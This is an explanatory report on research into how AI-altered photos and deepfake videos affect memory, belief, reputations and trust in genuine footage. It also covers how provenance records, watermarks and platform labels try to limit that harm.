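The researchers were more interested in what the students believed than in what they signed, so they had an actor pose as another participant in the waiting room and ask about the accusation. In the experiment with a single alleged theft, 10 of the 15 students who had watched the clip seemed fully convinced they had done it, as did 9 of the 15 who had only heard about the clip. In the other experiment, the researchers accused students of three thefts, which outsiders rated as much less plausible. Watching the clips made a large difference there, with 11 of the 15 students who saw them seeming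 fully convinced, compared with 2 of the 15 who had only heard about them.

Most of these students came to believe they had done it without remembering it. When the actor asked one of them whether they remembered it happening, the student answered, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear". Only 3 of the 30 students who watched doctored clips went on to describe how they had done it. Nash and Wade explain this with a model in which people who can't recall an event begin to doubt their memory and look for outside evidence, which the video supplies. They suspected that more time and repeated imagining would have turned more of the beliefs into memories, but for ethical reasons they did not test this.

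The experiments also had no group that was accused without any mention of a video, so they can't separate the effect of the footage from the pressure of being accused. Wade, Green and Nash (2010), in *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, added such a group and accused someone other than the participant. Each of 60 participants gambled beside a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Later, an experimenter claimed that the partner had cheated and asked the participant to sign a witness statement, but only if they had seen the cheating.

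According to the University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*, nearly 40% of the people who watched a doctored video signed when first asked, and another 10% signed when asked again. Of those who had only heard of a video, 10% signed, as did about 5% of those who had heard nothing about one. Wade and colleagues reported a threefold difference, so the university's figures for these last two groups may leave out people who signed at the second request. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

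Some witnesses may have signed without remembering the false event, because they trusted the video and assumed they hadn't been paying attention, or because they wanted to be helpful. Either way, the statement could be used in disciplinary action against their partner. The result suggests that altered frames can also damage the evidence used to correct them. Fact-checkers and courts rely partly on people who were there, and those people see the same pictures online as everyone else.

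### Opinions that survive a warning

People are often still somewhat influenced by a picture after a warning that it is false. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this effect in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people.

Two of the experiments used a one-minute clip in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit in a bar to taking a bribe. The researchers filmed one actor saying the words and used software to put another man's face on him. For the control group, they covered the incriminating words in the unaltered recording with slot machine noise, so viewers saw the same scene without learning about the bribe. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 (definitely yes).

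In the experiment with 275 people, some participants had no warning, some read beforehand that deepfakes exist, and others read that this particular video had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The researchers gave the same warnings to people who watched the unaltered recording of the confession. The control group, which had no confession to judge, gave an average guilt rating of −0.29.

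| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Unaltered confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The share of the fake's effect that survived the specific warning is the gap between warned viewers and the control group, divided by the gap between unwarned viewers and the control group:

(0.62 − (−0.29)) / (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 0.91 / 2.43 ≈ 0.37

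So the warning removed a little under two-thirds of the effect. Only 34 people saw the fake with the specific warning, and given the margin of error on the 0.91, the share of the effect that remained could be anywhere from roughly a tenth to two-thirds. In the experiment with 175 people, warned viewers again rated Carter more likely to be guilty than the control group did (0.87 against −0.40), and less suitable for public office.

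In the experiment with 223 people, an AI model trained on three minutes of an actor's speech generated a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. Viewers who received a specific warning rated her guilt at 1.04, while people who watched a real recording of the same confession without a warning rated it at 2.00. The experiment had no control group that saw no confession, so the effect that remained despite the warning is harder to measure.

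A deepfake can influence people even when they believe a warning that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the people who had been warned and said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In each experiment, about half of them (45% to 54%) still concluded that the person was guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

Part of this could be reasonable, because the group that accepted the warning seems to have included people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was fake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a viewer thinks there is a 40% chance that an official takes bribes, and then watches a confession that carries a warning. If the viewer thinks there is a 25% chance that the warning is wrong, and would take a genuine confession as proof of guilt, their estimate of the probability of guilt should rise to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55. A small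 increase in perceived guilt therefore need not be an error, although it would be for someone who was certain that the video was fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky raise a different problem, which they call "nested fiction". Carter never existed, so participants were judging an invented man from a video that was fake within an invented story. Some may have answered as they would about a film character, who is guilty if the film shows him committing the crime. The researchers found no sign of this confusion in participants' written explanations, but say they can't rule it out.

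A larger study found the same pattern with a more detailed story. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,250 people in Britain for each of two experiments. Everyone read a briefing of about 400 words on a hit-and-run crash, which included a witness's account, a statement about the victim's injuries and a local politician's comments on road safety. All but the control group then watched an AI-generated woman on a podcast name that politician as the driver. In both experiments, people given a specific deepfake warning rated the politician less guilty than people without one did, but still significantly more guilty than the control group did.

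Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the warning more effective by making the speaker less credible. Giving her an Indian accent instead of a British one slightly raised guilt ratings, the opposite of what they expected. They suspect British listeners were better at hearing faults in an artificial British voice. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The damaging introduction lowered guilt ratings, but even combined with the warning, it only roughly halved the video's effect compared with an unwarned video of the respected doctor.

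The leading explanation for why discredited claims continue to influence people is that they build a mental account of an event and dislike gaps in it. If a warning discredits the accusation against the only named driver, no one is left to blame for the crash, and the accusation is still the easiest way to complete the story. Spearing and colleagues think this may be why their warning did not fully work, whereas corrections in earlier research had often removed the effect of false claims about a person's character.

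If they are right, the wording of a correction should matter a lot for altered frames. "AI altered this picture" doesn't tell readers what Alex Pretti had in his hand, while "He was holding a phone, and here is the video" does. Fact-checkers could offer the fuller correction in Minneapolis, but not after the Idaho restaurant shooting, where they had no clear footage of the gunman. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of correction.

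### Damage without belief

A fake can also lower people's opinion of its target even when it hardly fools them. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, tested this with fakes of real politicians in the United States and the Netherlands. According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), the researchers surveyed more than 3,000 adults three times over about a week in 2021 and showed them either a genuine speech or a manipulated one. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appeared to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

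Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, which is unsurprising given how far the fakes were from the politicians' known views. Viewers still thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching, and the drop was largest among people who had supported the politicians. The videos did not change what viewers thought about the Capitol riot or other political questions. Fact-checks shown straight afterwards made people believe the fakes even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. By the end of the week, however, most of the damage had faded on its own.

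This fading is the best evidence here on how long such effects last, and it's fairly reassuring. But it may not apply to a picture that people keep seeing for weeks, as they did with the altered frame of Pretti's killing. Seeing the fake twice increased the damage among the American participants, though it didn't make the claims more believable.

The finding is most relevant to altered pictures of a named person. If a fake can lower people's opinion of someone even when they don't believe it, revealing that the White House had added tears to its picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong may not have undone their effect on how people saw her. This is only a possibility, because invented words and invented tears may affect people differently.

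### Whether video does more than words

Even with these results, the alarm may be overstated if a written lie would have done the same harm, and several studies suggest that it would. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested political deepfakes that a first-year undergraduate was asked to make quickly with online tools. The study used 443 participants to compare the videos with the same false scandals presented as text or synthetic audio. The videos planted false memories of the scandals and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text.

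Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, used much better fakes, made with industry partners and a professional actor. People again found the videos about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. Still, the deepfakes convinced more than 40% of a representative sample of Americans that an invented scandal had happened, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, also found that fake political videos, whether or not they were made with AI, were no more believable than the same disinformation in another form.

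By contrast, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), a study of 2,085 people, found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm, whereas fact-checks did not improve the politicians' reputations in the study of Pelosi and Buma. Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured, since a video could hurt a reputation without being more credible than text. But the undergraduate's deepfakes did not consistently affect voting intentions more than text did either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

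Corrections can also work better than the experiments with warnings suggest. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* followed up with 300 participants and found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories once they had learned the truth. But a full explanation from the experimenter is much more convincing than a one-line warning above a video, and few people who see an altered frame online receive that kind of explanation.

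The comparison with text may not apply to altered frames. A deepfake of a politician confessing mostly conveys words, which a written report could also convey. A sharpened still adds visual detail, such as the shape of a pistol in a hand, so it seems to offer proof that the written claim "he had a gun" does not.

The older experiments at Warwick are closer to this situation because they compared seeing altered footage with hearing that it existed. Across Nash and Wade's two experiments, 70% of the students who saw the footage became fully convinced of their guilt, against 37% of those who only heard about it. But the groups were small, and the students were under pressure from an experimenter. Nash and Wade also cite earlier work in which written descriptions of a false event produced more false beliefs than doctored photographs did, so even pictures aren't consistently more convincing than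 words.

### How well the results apply to altered frames

Most of the studies that changed part of a real picture were about memory. Pataranutaporn and colleagues edited photographs, and the Warwick researchers edited recordings of their own participants. The studies of warnings used a swapped face or a generated speaker, and those on political reputations and credibility mainly used fabricated speeches or scandals. The evidence on false memory therefore comes from material closer to altered frames than the evidence on continued influence does, but it covers only people who had seen or taken part in the original event.

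Altered frames also seem likely to keep some influence after a warning, since psychologists have found this effect with many kinds of false information, including plain text. The effect could be larger than in the deepfake experiments. A viewer who accepts that a confession is fake knows to discard all of it, but a viewer who learns that AI "enhanced" a frame of a real shooting doesn't know which details to discard, and may still believe in the invented pistol. The effect could also be smaller, because a real event usually leaves other evidence. Participants judging John Carter had no other evidence, but anyone who wanted to know how Pretti died could watch several genuine videos.

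An experiment on actual frames would not be difficult to run. Participants could watch a genuine, little-known clip in which an officer confronts a man whose phone is barely visible. The next day, some would see a real still from the clip, some would see an AI-enhanced still that showed the phone as a pistol, and others would read a post claiming that the man had a pistol. Of those who saw either false version, a third would get no correction, a third would learn only that the claim or picture was false, and a third would learn this and also see a clear, genuine frame of the phone.

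Researchers would then ask what the man was holding, how sure participants were, and whether the officer had acted reasonably. Different people should answer after ten minutes, a week and a month, because answering once can make a memory more lasting. If 20% of one group remembered a pistol and 30% of another did, about 300 people in each would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

A clear difference in results between the enhanced still and the written post would count against the view that better fakes add little to a false caption. If the genuine frame removed an error that remained after the correction alone, that would support the theory about gaps in people's mental accounts and give fact-checkers a reason to put the real picture first. If all the groups gave much the same answers after a month, the fear of lasting false memories would look exaggerated, at least for people who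 see an altered frame only once.

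## Do altered frames make people doubt genuine footage?

Warnings about fake video make people more suspicious of genuine video, at least for the next few minutes. It is much less clear that fakes lower trust in the news, because experiments have found little or no such drop. People who falsely dismiss true evidence benefit more reliably when the evidence is a written report than when it is a video.

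These effects can occur separately. Someone may wrongly call a clip fake and still trust the newspaper that published it, and a politician's denial can win support from people who think the recording is real. Most of the experiments used face swaps or genuine speeches, not altered frames.

### How many genuine frames would viewers reject?

Viewers in the *FakeParts* study flagged 58.8% of inpainted clips and 24.2% of genuine ones as fake. If AI had altered 50 of the 1,000 frames in a news feed, viewers would, at those rates, flag about 29 altered frames and 230 genuine ones. Only about 11% of the frames they flagged would be altered.

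The result depends heavily on how common altered frames are. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of frames that AI has altered, the share of accusations that are right is:

*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula for deepfakes. The table shows the formula's results for feeds with different numbers of altered frames.

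| Altered frames per 1,000 | Altered frames flagged | Genuine frames flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 242 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 240 | 2.4% |
| 50 | 29 | 230 | 11.3% |
| 200 | 118 | 194 | 37.8% |
| 500 | 294 | 121 | 70.8% |

Accusations that a frame is altered are right more often than wrong only when altered frames make up more than about 29% of the feed. If editing becomes more common, these accusations will be right more often, even if nobody gets better at spotting altered frames.

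People who are just scrolling probably flag far less than people in an experiment. If they flagged 10% of altered frames and 2% of genuine ones (invented figures), they would catch 5 of the 50 altered frames and reject 19 genuine ones instead of 230. About 79% of the frames they flagged would still be genuine, but the total damage depends largely on how often people question footage. The calculation doesn't show that altered frames cause the false alarms, since people would presumably misjudge some genuine clips anyway.

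### What a warning does to genuine video

Lewis and colleagues showed British viewers five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips, while another saw four genuine clips and a high-quality deepfake. Neither group received a warning about fakes. When asked, about a third of each group (34.1% and 32.9%) said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, and the clip they picked most often was genuine. "Out of the ordinary" could mean many things besides fake, so these figures overstate how many people doubted the clips.

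Participants who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but not significantly more likely to do so when the deepfake was there. They seem to have been more suspicious without being much better at finding fakes.

A third group of 365 people learned in advance that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of them selected only the deepfake, and the rest selected at least one genuine clip. Lewis and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that warnings also make people doubt authentic video.

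But ordinary mistakes could explain most of it. In the *FakeParts* study, people caught 61.2% of face swaps and accepted 75.8% of genuine clips. If their judgements were independent, the chance of judging one face swap and four genuine clips all correctly would be 0.612 × 0.758⁴, or about 20%, which is close to what Lewis and colleagues found. The *FakeParts* participants also knew they were looking for fakes, so the match doesn't rule out an effect of the warning. Measuring that effect would have required an unwarned group that answered the same question.

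Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, did make this comparison. They filmed an actor as a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine, then made a second version with a swapped face. Each of 1,396 participants saw one version. Half also read a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said, but the warning did not identify this video as fake. Participants then rated, from −3 to +3, how far they agreed that a computer had faked or manipulated the video.

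The notice raised suspicion of the fake by 0.5 points and suspicion of the genuine video by 0.73 points. In a second experiment, 1,925 people watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. The notice raised the share who called the clip a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

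This is good evidence that a warning can make people doubt genuine footage, but the notice was right above the clip, and viewers might reasonably have taken it as a hint that the clip was fake. Someone who had read an article about deepfakes a week earlier would have no such hint. Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how long the suspicion lasted.

Poor picture quality can have a similar effect. In the lecture experiment by Wegmann and colleagues, viewers suspected alteration more often when the picture was hard to watch. They were right, because the researchers had distorted it. But if blur and jerky movement have the same effect, people will be especially ready to doubt phone and security footage, which is often the only record of a shooting.

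### Genuine footage that people called fake

On January 28, 2026, the day Senator Durbin displayed the altered frame of Alex Pretti's killing, The News Movement published genuine footage of Pretti from eleven days before his death. Its crew had been filming a documentary about immigration agents in Minneapolis. The video shows Pretti shouting at agents, apparently spitting towards their vehicle and kicking out its taillight. An agent then pulls him to the ground. Pretti has what looks like a handgun in his waistband but never reaches for it.

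Conservative commentators used the video to portray Pretti as violent. Some people who sympathised with him declared that AI had made it. The newsletter The Present Age collected their comments in *“That's AI” (It Isn’t)*. One person asked others to "stop spreading AI videos", and another refused to accept the video without sworn testimony from whoever had filmed it and at least one other witness.

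Much of that support already existed. BBC journalists used facial recognition software and found a 97% match with Pretti. CBS News confirmed that the location was Minneapolis, and a spokesperson for Pretti's family said he was the man in the video. A local lawyer had separately filmed the confrontation. Snopes (2026) found that videos of the confrontation were real.

According to the newsletter, commenters rejected the video because "it's AI" has become a respectable way to dismiss unwelcome evidence. This seems plausible, since the video complicated their view of Pretti. Without AI, some might have said the man was someone else. But the headless agent and the invented muzzle flash were circulating the same week, so anyone looking for a reason to doubt footage of Pretti could point to real examples. The comments show that people rejected genuine footage, but not how many did or whether the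 altered frames influenced them. The New York Times' *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America’s political crisis* likewise reports that people were suspicious of genuine videos from Minneapolis. DW's *Are ICE fakes trying to drown out real videos?* (2026) argues that false clips were drowning out evidence of the shootings.

*Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a similar accusation during the war in Iran. An X account claimed that The New York Times had published an AI-generated picture of huge crowds in Tehran after Iran named a new supreme leader. The picture was an authentic photograph taken by a photojournalist.

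In July 2026, an altered picture directly caused an accusation that a genuine one was fake. On July 12, Senator Mitch McConnell's office released a photograph of him holding a newspaper in a convalescent setting, with his wife, Elaine Chao. An X user posted what looked like a close-up of the newspaper, with crisp but garbled lettering, and wrote, "There is the newspaper he is reading." The close-up seemed to prove that AI had generated the photograph.

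Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, enlarged the same part of the photograph in Photoshop to check whether it contained the garbled newspaper text shown in the close-up. The copy on X was 713 by 660 pixels, and enlarging it produced blurry text with no legible letters, garbled or otherwise. The layout matched that day's Washington Post sports section, which had a photograph of the college baseball player Chris Hacopian. The fake close-up had turned the gold chains around his neck into something like grime and his team's logo into a distorted New York Yankees logo. AI enhancement had therefore created the errors that seemed to expose the photograph as fake.

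Fact-checkers tell people to look for signs such as garbled text, which Tuquero's guide to false images from Iran includes. A reader who follows this advice while looking at an enhanced copy will find garbled text and wrongly attribute it to the original. The X user may have made the same mistake. Thompson could expose the error because the newspaper existed independently of the photograph. An invented flaw in a stranger's face or a patch of wall would be much harder to expose.

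### Trust in the news

A person can reject one video without losing trust in the news, and experiments have found little sign that a single fake or a single false accusation does lasting damage. Lewis and colleagues cite a British experiment that used a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Of the 2,005 participants, 16% believed Obama had said it and 33% were unsure. About 36% were unsure when the video didn't explain the trick, compared with 27.5% when it did.

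Unsure participants also trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale. But the deceptive versions made only an extra 8.5% of viewers unsure, so this uncertainty lowered average trust by about 0.015 points (0.085 × 0.175). The deceptive versions had no measurable effect on trust in any other way. The experiment is better evidence that fakes make people uncertain than that they make people distrust the news. It also lacked a control group that saw no deepfake.

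False accusations of fakery do not seem to reduce trust in the media either. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, found no significant drop in trust after politicians denied true stories. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found none after politicians called genuine videos deepfakes. In the second study, people who thought a genuine video was manipulated trusted the media somewhat less (a correlation of −0.20), but those who already distrusted the media may have been quicker to suspect the video.

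Both groups of researchers measured trust within minutes of a single denial, so their reassuring results may not apply to people who hear accusations of fakery every week for years. Trust was also low to begin with, which Schiff and colleagues suggest may help explain why it didn't fall further. Between 23% and 33% of the people in their comparison groups, who had seen a scandal but no denial, said they trusted the media.

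### When politicians deny true evidence

The liar's dividend exists only if calling genuine footage fake helps the person who does it. Two remarks by President Trump illustrate the tactic but don't show that it works. In the autumn of 2025, he said that footage of Ronald Reagan defending free trade was "probably AI", although it came from the US National Archives. He had earlier said that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

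Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real stories fake. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response, while others saw a denial attributed to the politician, which falsely claimed that the story was misleading or the video was a deepfake. One version of the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. The researchers had written the denials and told participants so afterwards.

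Two of the experiments compared written reports with videos of the same incidents. The table shows how much each kind of denial raised support for the politician, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Kind of denial | After a written report | After a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | No significant gain |
| February 2021 | Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | No significant gain |
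| November 2022 | Nobody can know what is true | 0.24 | No significant gain |
| November 2022 | Opponents are to blame | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Denying a written report gives a politician a modest but useful gain in support. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the incident and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a denial. When people watched video of the incident instead, a denial raised support in only one of the four tests, so people in these experiments still gave recordings more weight than written accounts.

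Part of the difference may come from the wording of the denials. The politician only had to say that a written report was false, but to deny a video he had to say that someone had made a deepfake, which is a bigger claim. Grohmann and colleagues point out that the videos may also have been harder to deny because half of them seemed somewhat familiar to participants.

The results partly contradict Simon, Altay and Mercier, who expected denials to work mainly through partisanship. Blaming opponents after a written report raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people who shared the politician's party, but also by 0.17 among supporters of the other party. But the results fit Simon and colleagues' view that the technology itself matters little, since politicians can deny a written story without AI. In the experiment that compared different responses, claiming misinformation worked better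 than apologising and at least as well as simply denying the story.

It is also unclear whether people believed the denials. When Schiff and colleagues asked directly whether the politician had "really said" the words in a written report, 44% of those who saw no response agreed, compared with 35–36% of those who saw a denial. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions had found no consistent change in belief. Some people may have liked the politician for fighting back while still believing the story.

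Grohmann and colleagues found a much larger effect with video. In early 2024, 182 people, mostly students, watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech and imagined seeing it online with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology from the politician or the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the politicians at about 4.2 after the false claim and about 3.0 after the apology.

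The apology may have lowered the leadership rating, because it admits the offence, and no group saw the video without a response. The study therefore can't show how much of the 1.2-point difference came from the lie. The lie changed how people judged the footage by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale from "not technically manipulated" to "technically manipulated", but that change accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings.

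Even a supposed apology from one of the politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas, did not persuade its readers, on average, that the video of him was genuine. They still rated the video 4.09 for manipulation, where 4 meant undecided. They had just read a definition of deepfakes, which may have made them more suspicious.

These experiments took place before ordinary phone apps could edit a video from a typed request. If people now think video is easy to fake, denying genuine footage may work better than it did in 2021 or 2022. The share of Schiff and colleagues' participants who had never heard of deepfake technology fell from 22% to 8% over that period. They suggest this as one possible reason why a denial worked against video only in the later experiment, along with heightened partisanship around the 2022 elections.

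### Is some added scepticism healthy?

Some loss of confidence in footage is reasonable, because people can now alter a clip by typing a sentence. A viewer who trusts an unsourced frame as much as they would have ten years ago probably trusts it too much. But extra doubt improves people's judgement only if it lowers their trust in altered footage more than their trust in genuine footage. Researchers call the ability to tell the two apart discernment.

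Ternovski and colleagues' notice did not help participants tell the genuine video from the fake. It raised suspicion of the genuine video slightly more than of the fake, though the difference was not statistically significant. This was a hard test, because participants couldn't tell the two versions apart even without the notice.

After the notice, the share who wrongly called the genuine Romney clip a deepfake rose by about ten percentage points, while the share who gave a neutral answer fell from 45.9% to 40.6%. The warning therefore didn't lead more people to suspend judgement, which would have done less harm than calling a genuine clip fake. For the face-swapped video in the other experiment, the share who correctly called it a deepfake rose by about eleven points, from 24.2% to 35.4%.

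If a warning had the same effects on a feed of 1,000 frames, 50 of them altered, viewers would catch about 6 more altered frames and reject about 99 more genuine ones. The warning would do more good than harm only if believing an altered frame were at least 18 times as harmful as rejecting a genuine one. That might be true of a frame that falsely shows a named person committing murder, but it seems unlikely for most pictures. If half the frames were altered, believing an altered frame would only need to be about as harmful as rejecting a genuine one.

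Other warnings have done better. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with a bribery confession, a general warning about deepfakes lowered guilt ratings twice as much for the face-swapped video as for the genuine one. But the warning also removed more than a quarter of the genuine confession's effect on guilt ratings, measured against people who saw no confession. The groups were small, and guilt ratings only indirectly measure whether people thought the video was real.

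Teaching people what to look for may also help. In a study described by a researcher in the Conway Daily Sun, written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. That would improve discernment only if people did not also become more likely to reject genuine videos. The training study described earlier found no significant drop in the sharing of real images, but the benefit of the training soon faded.

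Healthy scepticism should also respond to evidence. It was sensible to wait for confirmation when the video of Pretti kicking a taillight first appeared, but much less so to keep calling it AI after his family had identified him. The experiments on warnings didn't test whether people drop their doubts when evidence arrives, because participants saw a clip once and received no later confirmation.

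### What a lasting loss of trust would look like

Existing experiments can't show whether doubt is building up over the years. In Schiff and colleagues' comparison groups, 28% of people trusted the media in February 2021, 33% that spring, and 23% in each of two experiments in November 2022. These were different people, recruited through two survey companies, and they had all just seen a scandal. The changes could easily reflect who took part.

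Even a good annual survey would detect a slow decline in trust only after several years. If 30% of 2,000 randomly chosen people trust the news, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, and nearly three for the difference between two years. A fall of one point a year would take about three years to exceed that margin. Such a fall could also have many causes besides altered pictures.

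A more useful study would follow the same few thousand people for at least five years. Each year, without warning beforehand, they would judge a new set of genuine and altered clips, matched for difficulty and including plenty of blurry phone footage. They would also rate their trust in written reports of similar events. If they judged more genuine clips to be altered each year without getting better at telling the two apart, doubt would be spreading. If their trust in written reports fell just as fast, altered footage would probably not be the main cause.

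The researchers could also compare people who had seen a notorious altered frame with similar people who had not, first within a week and again a year later. If the difference disappeared, that would suggest people recover from each episode. If it grew with every new case, that would support Rini's fear that exposed fakes damage trust in recordings in general. Some of the clips should carry a news agency's name and others the name of an unknown account. If trust fell only for the unknown accounts, the result would favour Habgood-Coote's view, because people would still be accepting recordings from sources they had reason to trust.

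## Can labels, provenance records and rules limit the harm?

Marks on AI-made pictures already help fact-checkers, but they don't yet help ordinary viewers much, partly because platforms often fail to display them. Displaying every mark wouldn't solve the harder problem of separating harmless edits from ones that change what the frame shows. A useful mark has to make that distinction because nearly all footage is processed in some way.

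Suppose, using invented figures, that a feed of 1,000 frames contains 50 that AI altered in a misleading way and 150 that AI only brightened or tidied up. If 60% of each kind still carry a mark when they reach the platform, and the platform labels every marked frame "AI", it will label 120 frames, of which only 30 are misleading. Every label is accurate, but a viewer who takes "AI" to mean "false" will be wrong about three out of four labelled frames. Another 20 misleading frames are among the 880 without a label, so a missing label is only mild reassurance.

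### Provenance records

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes OpenAI and Meta. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a record works roughly as follows.

1. A camera or editing program lists statements about the file, such as when someone created it, with which tool, and what edits followed.
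2. The program calculates a hash of the content, a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone changes the content.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret cryptographic key.
4. Software that later opens the file recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has changed the picture or the statements without signing again, the check fails.

When someone edits a picture that already has a record, the editing program can create a new record that lists the latest edits and links to the old one. C2PA gives the example of a newspaper that crops a photojournalist's picture and darkens its edges. If the camera signed the original, the published picture's record can lead back to that original.

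Provenance records use IPTC codes to show how AI was used in a picture. One code means that a model made the whole picture. Another means that a generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced an existing picture, whether by tidying the sky or adding a pistol. A platform that reads only this code can't tell those edits apart.

The standard also lets an editor record where the change is. In one of C2PA's examples, a rectangle marks the place where a tool removed a tree from the background. In another, AI replaces a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video, inside a rectangle that covers 13.5% of the picture. A news site could use these data to outline the altered area. The record can include the user's prompt, which would show whether someone had asked the tool to sharpen the picture or to add a gun, though C2PA warns that prompts may contain private information.

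Recording the edited area is optional because some tools don't work on clearly defined regions. Many editors that take typed requests redraw the whole frame, so an accurate record would have to mark every pixel as AI output and wouldn't distinguish the pistol from the street behind it.

A picture with a valid provenance record can still be misleading. Under the principles in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, software checks only whether the record's statements belong to the file, are correctly formatted and haven't been tampered with. A signer can leave out an edit, and a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. Records are also easily lost when people repost a picture, and resizing it or changing the file format can break them, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

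### Watermarks

Google DeepMind's SynthID puts a watermark in the pixels. Google trained two neural networks together, one to make changes too small for people to see and the other to recognise the resulting pattern, even after some editing. The watermark can survive a screenshot, which copies the pixels but not the provenance record.

The watermark survived in the altered frame of Alex Pretti's killing. Briceño uploaded a copy to Gemini on January 26, 2026, when the picture was already on several platforms, and Gemini found the watermark. This showed that Google's tool had created or edited the picture, but not which details were wrong or what the user had asked for. Briceño suggested that someone might have asked the tool to "enhance" a screenshot.

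OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026 and released a public checker called Verify. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) describes how a fact-checker used Verify that October to check a video that was fully generated, not an altered recording. OpenAI lists images, audio files and PDFs as the formats Verify supports, but not video, and the fact-checker uploaded a thumbnail. Verify found the watermark in the thumbnail, which is encouraging for anyone who has only a screenshot of an altered video.

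Gemini could not have confirmed this. Both companies use SynthID, but Gemini recognises only Google's marks. Someone with a suspicious frame may therefore have to try several checkers, and none will help if the tool that altered the frame adds no watermark. Google's checker found nothing in the generated video of the Indonesian gym accident.

Even a positive result is easy to misread. OpenAI says it means that an OpenAI tool generated or exported the file, and that it doesn't show whether the content is accurate. Someone who asks a chatbot to brighten a genuine frame may get back a watermarked picture. A person who wanted to discredit real footage could do this, post the edited frame and invite others to check it for AI.

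A negative result is also inconclusive. The picture may be genuine, another company's tool may have made it, or cropping and compression may have destroyed the signal. Verify therefore reports no conclusion when it finds nothing.

### How often platforms label AI content

Most people will never run such a check, so they depend on platforms to do it for them. In an October 2025 audit, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-made pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%, while TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own tool.

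Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 pictures and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 pictures and was the only platform that had not improved. Labelling depended on the tool that made the picture, the platform and even the device used to upload it.

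Companies also sometimes fail to read each other's signals. IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Instagram recognised some Meta AI pictures that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta's tool marked those pictures with an IPTC data field and apparently did not add a C2PA record.

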